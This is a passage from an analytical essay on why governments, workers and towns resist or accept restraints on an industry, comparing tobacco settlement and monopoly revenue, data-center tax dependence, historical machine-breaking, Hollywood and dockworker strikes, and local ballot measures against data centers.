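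Many states sold bonds backed by future settlement payments to get the money sooner. Investors in a typical tobacco bond could collect only from the settlement, so they would bear the loss if smoking fell faster than forecast. A state that had sold all its future payments therefore had less reason to worry about cigarette sales than one that had sold none. But most states had kept some of the payments, and several wanted to sell more bonds. In the spring of 2003, California planned to sell $2 billion of them and New York planned a $4.2 billion offering that also drew on income taxes, according to a news report reposted by Reclaim Democracy.

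That March, Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about the risks of "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. A company that appeals such a verdict normally has to post a bond to guarantee payment if the appeal fails, and Byron set this one at $12 billion. According to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*, the company had a payment of about $2.5 billion to the states due on April 15, and its general counsel wrote to the attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether the company could pay.

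The 37 attorneys general wanted a bond small enough for the settlement payments to continue but large enough to protect the Illinois smokers. In a press release, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General quoted their brief as defending "the interests of innocent third parties", meaning the states and their citizens, not Philip Morris. The attorneys general argued that more than half of the settlement money in fiscal 2003 went to public health programs, and that a missed payment would cause "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall". They also called the bond "self defeating", because a bankrupt Philip Morris could not provide the security the smokers were asking for.

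Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, saw no benefit to public health either. "They're going to sell just as many cigarettes even if they're in receivership," he said, as quoted in Klotz's *Strange Bedfellows, Good Allies*, a commentary by a bond dealer who told his customers to find the states' position reassuring. The attorneys general sided with Philip Morris but also threatened to sue it if it missed the payment, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*.

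Edmondson was probably right that a bankruptcy court would have kept the factories running. The brief's claim that Philip Morris could not pay was weaker. Maine refused to sign, and the Bangor Daily News praised its decision because the other states had taken the company at its word. Philip Morris's parent, Altria, had earned more than $11 billion the year before. An economist who testified for the smokers said Philip Morris could raise its prices to pay for the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*. California, which had the most to lose at $330.7 million, did not sign either.

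The public health argument also needs some qualification. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* cited a finding that only 4% of the states' settlement money that year went to preventing tobacco use. Most of the settlement money spent on health went to things like medical care for the poor. That is a good use of money, but it gave the states a reason to want the payments and did little to reduce smoking.

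Byron halved the bond in mid-April, and Philip Morris said it would pay on time. In August he restored the $12 billion bond after an appeals court ruled that he had to follow the usual formula. The following month the Illinois Supreme Court accepted a $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. In 2005 the same court threw out the verdict. Nobody can tell how much the brief influenced any of these decisions, since judges have their own reasons not to bankrupt a company before it can appeal.

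The payment at risk was only about half a percent of the states' annual general fund spending, but it was due within days and many states had already included it in their budgets, as Edmondson told reporters in the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. The states were much less worried about a slow decline in payments. Many raised cigarette taxes in 2002 and 2003 to close their deficits, even though lower sales would reduce their future settlement payments. Dependence on the money seems to have led them to protect the company from a sudden shock more than to protect smoking.

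Beyond this one case, dozens of states have passed laws that cap appeal bonds, and some of the caps cover only tobacco companies that joined the settlement.

### Tobacco monopolies and oil exporters

Other governments own more of the business or rely on it for more of their money.

| Government | Source | Approximate share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| China | Taxes and profits from its tobacco monopoly | 7% of the national budget (2024) |
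| Japan | Tobacco taxes | Under 2% of national and local taxes |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 60% (2024) |
| Iraq | Oil | About 90% |

The China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly half the world's cigarettes and paid the Chinese treasury about 1.5 trillion yuan in 2024, or more than $200 billion. The same officials run the company and the agency that regulates it. That agency belongs to the government committee responsible for carrying out the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to keep the industry out of health policy.

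China has nevertheless raised tobacco taxes. In 2009 the monopoly absorbed the increase and left retail prices alone, so the money moved from the government's profits to its tax receipts. In 2015 the government let prices rise, and cigarette sales fell that year and the next. In 2014 officials drafted a national ban on smoking in indoor public places, which would have brought in no revenue, and a decade later it was still not law. This pattern fits the worked example, though many Chinese officials also smoke and local governments in tobacco-growing provinces have their own reasons to object.

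Japan sold part of its tobacco monopoly to investors, but the law still requires the government to own more than a third of the company, Japan Tobacco. The finance ministry oversees the industry under a 1984 law whose aims include stable tax revenue. In 2018 Japan passed a law against indoor smoking that exempted more than half of the country's restaurants. Restaurants had lobbied for the exemption, and their customers' smoking habits may have mattered more than the government's dividends.

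Oil-exporting governments depend on oil revenue far more than any government depends on tobacco revenue. A Saudi minister who agreed to phase out oil would be giving up the money that pays teachers and soldiers. But Saudi Arabia sells most of its oil abroad, so it has more reason to fight limits on oil use in other countries than at home. Norway discourages oil use at home, where it has taxed carbon since 1991 and nearly all new cars are electric, but it still licenses new oil and gas fields for export. It puts its oil income into a fund and spends only a small percentage of the fund each year. This protects its budget from a sudden fall in the oil price, but the government has still not chosen to stop drilling.

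### Does dependence lead to weaker control?

The evidence is suggestive but rarely isolates the effect of government revenue. In *The Carbon Curse* (2013), Jörg Friedrichs and Oliver Inderwildi argued that countries rich in fossil fuels tend to emit more carbon for each dollar of output. They gave four reasons: drilling produces emissions, cheap fuel crowds out other energy sources, companies have less reason to save energy, and citizens expect subsidies. Only the last is mainly political, and it has more to do with public demand than with the government's need for revenue.

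Research on cigarettes complicates the case against public ownership. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several former republics sold their cigarette factories to multinational companies. Anna Gilmore and Martin McKee (2005) found that smoking grew faster in these countries than in those that kept the companies out. The new owners advertised and sold cigarettes more aggressively than the state had. A government that sells its tobacco company removes one conflict of interest but may create a stronger lobby.

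The role of revenue is clearer in American alcohol policy. Around 1910, alcohol taxes supplied about 30% of federal revenue, which made a national ban hard to afford. In *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard argued that the income tax, introduced in 1913, removed this obstacle and made Prohibition possible in 1920. When the Depression cut income tax receipts, Congress wanted the alcohol taxes back, and Prohibition ended in 1933. The timing fits their argument well, but this is one case, and Prohibition had also become unpopular for other reasons.

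Some governments have accepted a loss of revenue to restrict a product. Thailand banned cigarette advertising in 1992 and required plain packaging in 2019, although it owned the country's main cigarette company. Its example suggests that a strong health movement can overcome a moderate fiscal interest. Denmark, then the largest oil producer in the European Union, stopped licensing new fields in 2020 at an estimated cost of 13 billion kroner, or about $2 billion. Denmark is the weaker counterexample because its production was already declining and its budget hardly relied on oil. No government that gets most of its revenue from one product has chosen to phase it out.

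### Counties that live off data centers

The governments most dependent on AI are local ones. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and they were expected to bring in $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). They supply 38% of the county's general fund. Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, calculates in *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) that they account for 45% of local taxes and 69% of the growth in taxes.

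Residents have received much of this money as lower taxes. The Columbia Gorge News reported that the yearly tax on each $100 of property value fell about 30% between 2016 and 2025, from $1.145 to $0.805. The county estimates that it collects about $26 from data centers for every dollar it spends on services for them.

This revenue shrinks unless companies keep replacing old servers or building new data centers, because servers lose value quickly. Suppose a county taxes computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 and assesses a billion dollars' worth of servers at half their cost in the first year and a tenth in the fifth. The tax on those servers falls from about $21 million to about $4 million. Loudoun's officials have found the revenue hard to forecast, expecting too much one year, when upgrades were slow, and too little the next, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers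 revenue stabilization fund*. The county now saves some of the money for years when less comes in.

Neighboring Prince William County collected $465.9 million from data centers in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The county raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 per $100 in 2024 to $4.15 in 2025 and then to $4.50. Like a higher cigarette tax, these increases make the industry pay more but also give the county more to lose if the industry leaves. Data centers now supply about 28% of the taxes in the county's general fund, according to Potomac Local, and more than half of its general revenue goes to schools.

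Texas may also be coming to depend on revenue from data centers. Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* describes a study projecting that data centers will pay $5.1 billion a year in local property taxes by 2028. About three-quarters of current revenue goes to school districts. A business group that promotes data centers commissioned the study, and more than half of the projected total depends on unfinished projects. But the state government gives up more than $1 billion a year through a sales tax exemption for data centers, as Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*.

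Thirty-six states offer such incentives, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). These states forgo taxes in the hope of growth, whereas Loudoun already depends on revenue from the industry. Within one state, incentives can conflict with local governments' need for revenue. In Georgia, a watchdog group warned that tax breaks could cost school districts hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026).

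Even Loudoun has begun to rein in construction, Tom's Hardware reported in *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. Residents object to the noise, power lines and water use. One retired teacher told Marketplace in *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property taxes to stop the data centers. She may be unusual, but the people who get Loudoun's tax cut also live next to the buildings, whereas Philip Morris's payments did not come with a similar nuisance for the people who lived nearby.

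### What Washington gets from AI

The federal government has far more power over AI than any county does, and it gets a much smaller share of its revenue from AI. Spending on data centers is a poor measure of what the economy gains, even at the scale now expected. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that this spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroads or the highways took.

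In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imports. Imported chips count as investment and are then subtracted as imports, so they add nothing to GDP. Furman concludes that the construction boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the extra consumer spending encouraged by higher share prices is included.

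If federal revenue stays near its usual 17% of GDP, a 0.6% increase in GDP brings the treasury roughly $34 billion a year, or about 0.6% of federal revenue. Taxes on stock market gains could make the true figure higher. Furman's estimates exclude any increase in productivity, which he thinks is still small.

Politicians may care more about what happens if the boom ends. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, without a recession. He warns that this is only one model, and a president facing an election might not want to test it, especially since seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in American share values since ChatGPT appeared. But anything that might frighten investors, including higher interest rates, would raise the same fear, and most safety rules would not end the boom.

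The government has also begun to take more direct stakes. In 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that, according to court documents, Intel had already won (Stan, 2026, *'Rejection will have consequences'*). Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. The fall was larger than the yearly revenue estimated above, yet no federal program had to cut its budget, because nobody had planned to spend the money.

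The US government might next take a stake in the AI labs. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump spoke favorably of making the public a partner in AI companies, an idea that Senator Bernie Sanders also supports. The next month, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If a lab is worth $1 trillion, the public's share would be $50 billion, and a safety rule that reduced the lab's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion on paper. The rule could easily be worth that much, but officials would have to defend the loss, and the lab could present its own interest as the taxpayer's.

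The closest parallel to tobacco is a deal over chip exports. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which export controls had prevented, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Washington earns this money only if it allows the sales, and it earns more with every chip Nvidia sells.

Apart from that deal, governments do not yet depend on AI for revenue the way they have depended on tobacco. Loudoun does depend on the industry, but the county taxes buildings and servers, and it collects the same amount whether they run a chatbot or a payroll system. A law that required labs to test their models would reduce the county's revenue only if companies responded by building less. Loudoun also has no authority over how labs train those models. The federal government does, but it relies on AI mainly for growth. Officials may still resist restraint for the sake of growth,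 as they did for many industries, but they could accept a slower or safer version of AI without an immediate budget shortfall.

### Taxes on wages

AI could also reduce public revenue. The federal government gets about a third of its money from payroll taxes and about half from individual income taxes, most of which people pay on their wages.

Suppose a company replaces an unmarried worker who earns $80,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 a year. The worker's job brought the treasury roughly $21,000 a year in payroll and income taxes. The company's profit rises by about $66,000, including the payroll tax it no longer owes, and it pays 21% of that, or about $14,000, in tax. The AI company would pay only $4,200 more in tax even if the whole $20,000 were profit. The treasury loses money unless the worker finds another job or shareholders pay enough tax on their gains.

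Automation has not shrunk the tax base enough to show up in the federal budget. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effects on the labor market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". If automation starts to shrink the tax base, the treasury will have a reason to favor restraint that it never had with cigarettes. The government could also replace the lost money by taxing AI companies or the use of AI. It would then collect more as AI did more of the country's work, which would give it the same conflict of interest as a state that taxes cigarettes.

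## Workers and neighbors who organize against a technology

A worker replaced by a machine loses her pay long before the government notices the lost tax revenue. She has much more at stake than a shopper who pays a few extra dollars a year for sugar, and her coworkers risk losing their jobs at the same time. According to Olson's theory, such groups are more likely to organize than the general public.

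Neighbors can be in a similar position. Suppose a noisy plant would lower the value of 500 nearby houses by $20,000 each, and a $40,000 campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $4,000 to each household. No household would pay for it alone, but a dozen could split the cost and still come out ahead, and a group that small can easily meet to organize.

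Many workers also belong to a union, which has collected their dues before any dispute begins. Workers and towns can withhold something a company needs, such as labor or permission to build. This helps them less if the company can get it elsewhere.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines, usually at night, and signed their threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them worked on machines themselves, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology.

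The Luddite campaign began in March 1811 among the framework knitters around Nottingham, who made stockings on a machine invented more than 200 years earlier. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They broke those employers' frames and often left others alone.

The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to the machines themselves. Gig mills and shearing frames could do the croppers' work with far fewer people. The croppers asked Parliament to enforce a Tudor law that banned gig mills, but Parliament repealed it in 1809.

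Unions were illegal, so an open strike was risky. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because it let workers pressure an employer when they had few other ways to do so. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. That April, Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, where armed men were waiting, and two attackers died. Others murdered a mill owner later that month. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

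Some Nottingham employers raised piece rates for a while. The knitters asked for a law against the practices they disliked. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. The croppers got nothing lasting. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures showing that Yorkshire had five gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, by which time about a third of its croppers were out of work.

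In June 1816, raiders destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved the business to Devon, in the southwest of England, and went on making lace by machine.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had more success in 1830, although they were poorer and less organized. Threshing separates grain from the rest of the plant, and doing it by hand could provide up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Beginning in Kent that August, laborers broke machines, burned barns and sent letters signed "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties.

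Bad harvests and news of revolutions abroad contributed to the unrest. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much threshing machines contributed. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared their locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. After adjusting for population density and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

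This comparison could mislead because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of those.

Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect on rioting. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on England's heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers were. The heavy-soil parishes also had far fewer riots. From these differences, they estimated that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832.

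That figure is probably too high for a single machine, because each recorded machine stands for several unrecorded ones. If the records include only one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, each machine would have led to about 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that soil affected rioting only through the machines. Wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways, though they had been no more violent before 1830.

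In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Laborers who could leave for factory work seem to have had less reason to riot.

The army eventually put down the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them and sent nearly 500 people to penal colonies in Australia. Yet many farmers raised wages and put their machines away. Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the laborers were the most effective machine breakers of the century.

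A farmer had less to gain from his machine than a mill owner did. Farmers paid a local tax that supported unemployed laborers, so higher taxes offset part of what a machine saved in wages. Farmers also could not move their land elsewhere. It is uncertain how long the effect lasted. According to the abstract of a 2017 working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots, but the published article does not include that result.

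### What Hollywood's writers and actors won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike on May 2, 2023. Pay from streaming services was the largest issue, but the guild also asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts or supply source material for them, and not to train AI on its members' scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology.

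The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the writers' strike on July 14. Its members feared that studios would scan them once and reuse the scans indefinitely. With both unions on strike together for the first time since 1960, almost all scripted production in the United States stopped.

| | Writers | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Length of strike | 148 days | 118 days |
| Consent | A company cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees. | A company needs an actor's consent to create a digital replica and use it, and must describe the use reasonably specifically. |
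| Pay and credit | AI text does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's credit. | For a replica made on the job, the actor is generally paid for the days the work would have taken. For one made from existing material, the actor negotiates a fee. |
| Disclosure | A company must tell a writer if material it provides came from AI. | A company must notify the union if it uses a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor, and give it a chance to bargain over payment. |
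| Training AI | The guild kept the right to argue that existing contracts or law forbid it. | No ban. |

These terms regulate use, consent and pay but leave the technology legal. A studio can still generate a draft script, but if it hires a writer to fix the draft, it must treat her roughly as if she had started from scratch, which removes much of the saving. The actors' protection against synthetic performers is weaker, because their union won the right to bargain over their use but not to refuse it.

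The contracts also bind only the companies that signed them. In the fall of 2025, people used OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, to make clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. OpenAI had never signed the contracts, so SAG-AFTRA could not accuse it of breaking them. OpenAI tightened its rules after Cranston and the union complained, but it chose the new rules itself.

Video game performers needed a much longer strike to win similar protections. They stopped work in July 2024 and returned in June 2025 with a deal that required consent for digital replicas. The deal also let performers suspend that consent during a future strike, so that companies could not use the replicas to continue production without them.

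The 2023 film and television contracts ran until May 1, 2026 for writers and June 30 for actors. Before talks on new contracts, leaders of the actors' union discussed making studios pay the union a fee for using synthetic performers. People called the proposed fee the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress introduced in 2025.

The effect of such a fee would depend on its size. Suppose an actor costs $1,200 a day and a synthetic performer costs $200. A $1,000 fee would remove the saving and protect the actor's job. With a $300 fee, the studio would still save $700 by replacing her. The union would then earn money from what it was trying to discourage, as a state does when it taxes cigarettes.

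### Dockworkers and port automation

The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its contract already barred fully automated equipment, but its president, Harold Daggett, demanded a ban on semi-automated equipment too. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on October 1, 2024, and returned after three days, when employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years. The two sides postponed the automation question until January.

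Writers had needed almost five months to get their terms. A port strike works faster because it stops other companies' goods as well as the employer's business, and stores run short within weeks. The presidential election was also a month away. In December, President-elect Trump sided with the union, writing that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused workers.

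The final contract, which members approved in February 2025 by nearly 99%, runs until September 2030. It keeps the ban on full automation. Employers can add semi-automated cranes but must protect jobs when they do. The union therefore won stricter limits on technology than the writers or actors had, though less strict than it had demanded.

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in labor-saving machinery and change work rules. In return, employers promised not to lay off regular workers and paid $29 million over five and a half years, mostly toward early retirement and guaranteed wages. These terms protected existing members well but did little for people who would have joined them later, and the workforce shrank as cargo moved into containers.

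### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data center development (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

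Ohio had 21 of the data center ballot measures. Some towns banned data centers outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The volunteer group Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages put charter changes on the ballot. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

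A local ballot measure needs far fewer supporters than a statewide one. Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, had to collect 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning for a $6 billion data center, while a campaign for a statewide limit needed 413,487 in about three months. Port Washington, Wisconsin, was apparently the first American city to vote on the issue. In April 2026, 2,710 voters there were enough to pass a measure requiring voter approval for future tax districts of the kind that help pay for large projects. These figures come from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, which also lists campaigns that failed before any vote, including one in Independence, Missouri, where a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives.

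Most opponents worry about living near data centers. They object to the noise, the demand for water and land, air pollution from generators, and higher electricity bills. Some evidence supports the complaint about bills. The consulting firm E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of a recent rise in the price of reserve power on the largest US regional grid, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Plant closures, supply limits and flaws in the market caused the rest.

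Some people also object to AI itself or to the power of large technology companies, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). But a company that pays for its own power plant and cools its servers quietly could satisfy many neighbors without changing the models it trains.

### Whether local limits slow AI

Local opposition ended 16 data center projects, worth an estimated $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier, according to figures from the firm Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

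The industry is still growing very fast. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, count more than 300 local moratoriums, but they also cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the United States may add over 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, nearly half of it already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's statewide pause on environmental permits for larger facilities has delayed almost one gigawatt, or about 2% of the 2027 forecast.

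At this pace, cancellations could matter more in a few years. Davis and Olson map 539 planned sites, so cancelling 16 each quarter would remove about 12% of them in a year. But developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, and some cancelled projects reappear elsewhere.

In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data center. Annexation would have given the data center access to city water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued under the county's rules, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Amazon, the planned operator, dropped out after the switch, possibly because of the council's decision, but site work was under way by April 2026.

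Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 because of local opposition and said it would look for another nearby, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center* (2025). Some computing can move much farther. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models companies building data centers where power is available and sending the work there. It finds that this could relieve more than 95% of the capacity held up by slow grid connections, if governments allowed data to cross borders freely. The study is about power shortages, but companies can also move work to avoid local opposition. This is easier for training a model than for services that must respond instantly.

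No study has measured how much local limits slow AI. So far they seem to have raised costs and delayed particular projects without reducing national data center construction by much. A town that refuses a data center may be satisfied with that result, since it wanted the building to go somewhere else. For people who want to slow AI itself, local refusals help only if they spread faster than developers can find new sites, or if states adopt similar limits.

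### What people at risk of automation ask for

Writers and dockworkers blamed their employers' plans to automate, but most people who lose work to machines have no union to tell them what happened. Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer reviewed the research in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2022) and concluded that workers with routine jobs, such as clerks and assembly-line workers, had been the main losers from recent technology and were unusually likely to support populist parties. But the same technology created many winners, who tended to support the status quo. Gallego and Kurer also warned that voters may blame their losses on something else, such as immigration or trade.

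Few political parties propose limits on machines, so votes cannot show whether people want them, but surveys can. Gallego and three other researchers surveyed people in Spain for *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022). Most workers thought new technology had been good for their workplace. The worried minority favored slowing technological change but did not want noticeably more compensation, such as unemployment benefits.

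In most experiments in the United States, warnings about automation have changed few political opinions. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) describes three experiments in which she told workers how automation threatened jobs. They believed her, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang told Americans that highly capable AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the earliest date hardly changed support for retraining or a basic income.

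Expecting job losses may even make people less politically active. In experiments that Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm published in 2026, British and American participants read that AI would replace human labor. They then trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

The Spanish and American results differ partly because the researchers asked about different policies. Survey experiments also provide little evidence of what people do when their own employer announces layoffs. Someone who reads a paragraph about the economy may have a reason to worry, but it gives them no meeting to attend and nobody to negotiate with. The dockworkers and the people of Port Washington knew specifically which cranes and which building they were fighting. If AI removes jobs gradually and across many employers, the people who lose out may remain a diffuse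 interest even if there are many of them.

### When they settle for payment

A worker and her employer can often both gain from a deal that allows a machine to replace her. Suppose the machine costs $40,000 a year and she earns $90,000, so the employer saves $50,000. If she can find another job at $60,000, she loses $30,000, and any yearly payment between $30,000 and $50,000 leaves both of them better off than a ban would. If she cannot find another job, she loses $90,000. The employer will not pay that much to save $50,000, so the worker has reason to keep pushing for restrictions on the machine.

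This fits the finding that machines were less strongly linked to riots near factory towns. It also suggests that demands for restraint will grow if AI leaves displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. But workers who want a ban may still fail to get one, as the croppers did. The East Coast dockworkers, however, could stop a large part of the country's trade, and employers could not quickly replace them or move the ports. Their union also had its own reason to prefer restraint to payments for current members, because payments would not stop the union from shrinking.

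Writers and actors had less power over the technology itself, because studios could not stop other companies from developing it and would have feared competing without it. But writers and actors had power over scripts and famous faces, which they used to win terms requiring consent and payment. Such terms can still restrain a technology if they make it expensive enough, as the writers' rules partly do.

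Towns can turn down a project and the money that comes with it, because a zoning board does not have to show that the project's costs exceed its benefits. Whether they refuse seems to depend partly on who decides. In Tucson's case, county supervisors narrowly approved the $3.6 billion project after the developer promised the community $15 million, or about 0.4% of the project's cost, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*. Officials have a budget to balance and can use the money. Residents voting directly in November stood to get only a small share of any tax revenue and would have to live beside the building, and nearly everywhere they voted for limits.

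Among workers, the labs' own researchers have the most direct power to restrain frontier AI, because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees who signed July's letter on pacing AI research asked for government help but did not threaten to stop work. If AI automates more of that research, such a threat will become less effective each year.

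## Disasters and scandals that change the balance

Dockworkers and the residents of Port Washington knew what threatened them. Most people at risk from a dangerous product do not, so campaigners have to spend money telling them. After a disaster, millions of people learn of the danger from the news, at no cost to the campaign.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the politics that followed depended on the kind of disaster. Some disasters led to laws within months, while others mostly gave each side more material for an existing dispute.

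### How a disaster changes the contest

Even after a disaster, a household with $200 at stake has little reason to pay for a campaign. But politicians now expect voters to notice and credit those who sponsor a bill. Defending the industry also becomes riskier, because a rival can replay a senator's praise for the company next to pictures of the victims. Some of the industry's usual allies stop defending it publicly, even if they still agree with it.

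Public alarm after a disaster or scandal rarely lasts. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that alarm about a problem tends to fade once people get bored or learn what solving it would cost.

A disaster is more likely to produce a law if somebody already has a bill. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and that major change is most likely when all three come together in a brief "policy window". Suppose attention lasts six months. A bill that has already been through hearings might need four more months, while a new one might need a year. Only the older bill could pass in time, and its sponsors will have decided most of its contents before the disaster.

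According to a student's summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found crises more important in transportation policy than in health policy, partly because a crash is more visible than an illness and harms many people in one place. Birkland's model, outlined in lecture slides on the same site, explains the attention a disaster gets by its media coverage, damage, deaths and geographic scope, by who speaks up about it, and by existing attitudes to policy.

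### Three disasters that produced laws

| | Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Thalidomide, 1962 | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal already waiting | A new food and drug law, first introduced in 1933 | Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, introduced in 1961 | Oil spill liability bills, debated since the mid-1970s |
| Industry's position | Medicine and cosmetics makers had fought the bill for years | Drug companies opposed much of it, above all limits on patents | Oil and shipping companies wanted federal law to pre-empt state liability laws |
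| Time to law | 8 months | Under 3 months from the main US news story | 17 months |

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture on animals. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Companies did not need government approval to sell a new drug at the time. The FDA could seize the bottles only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

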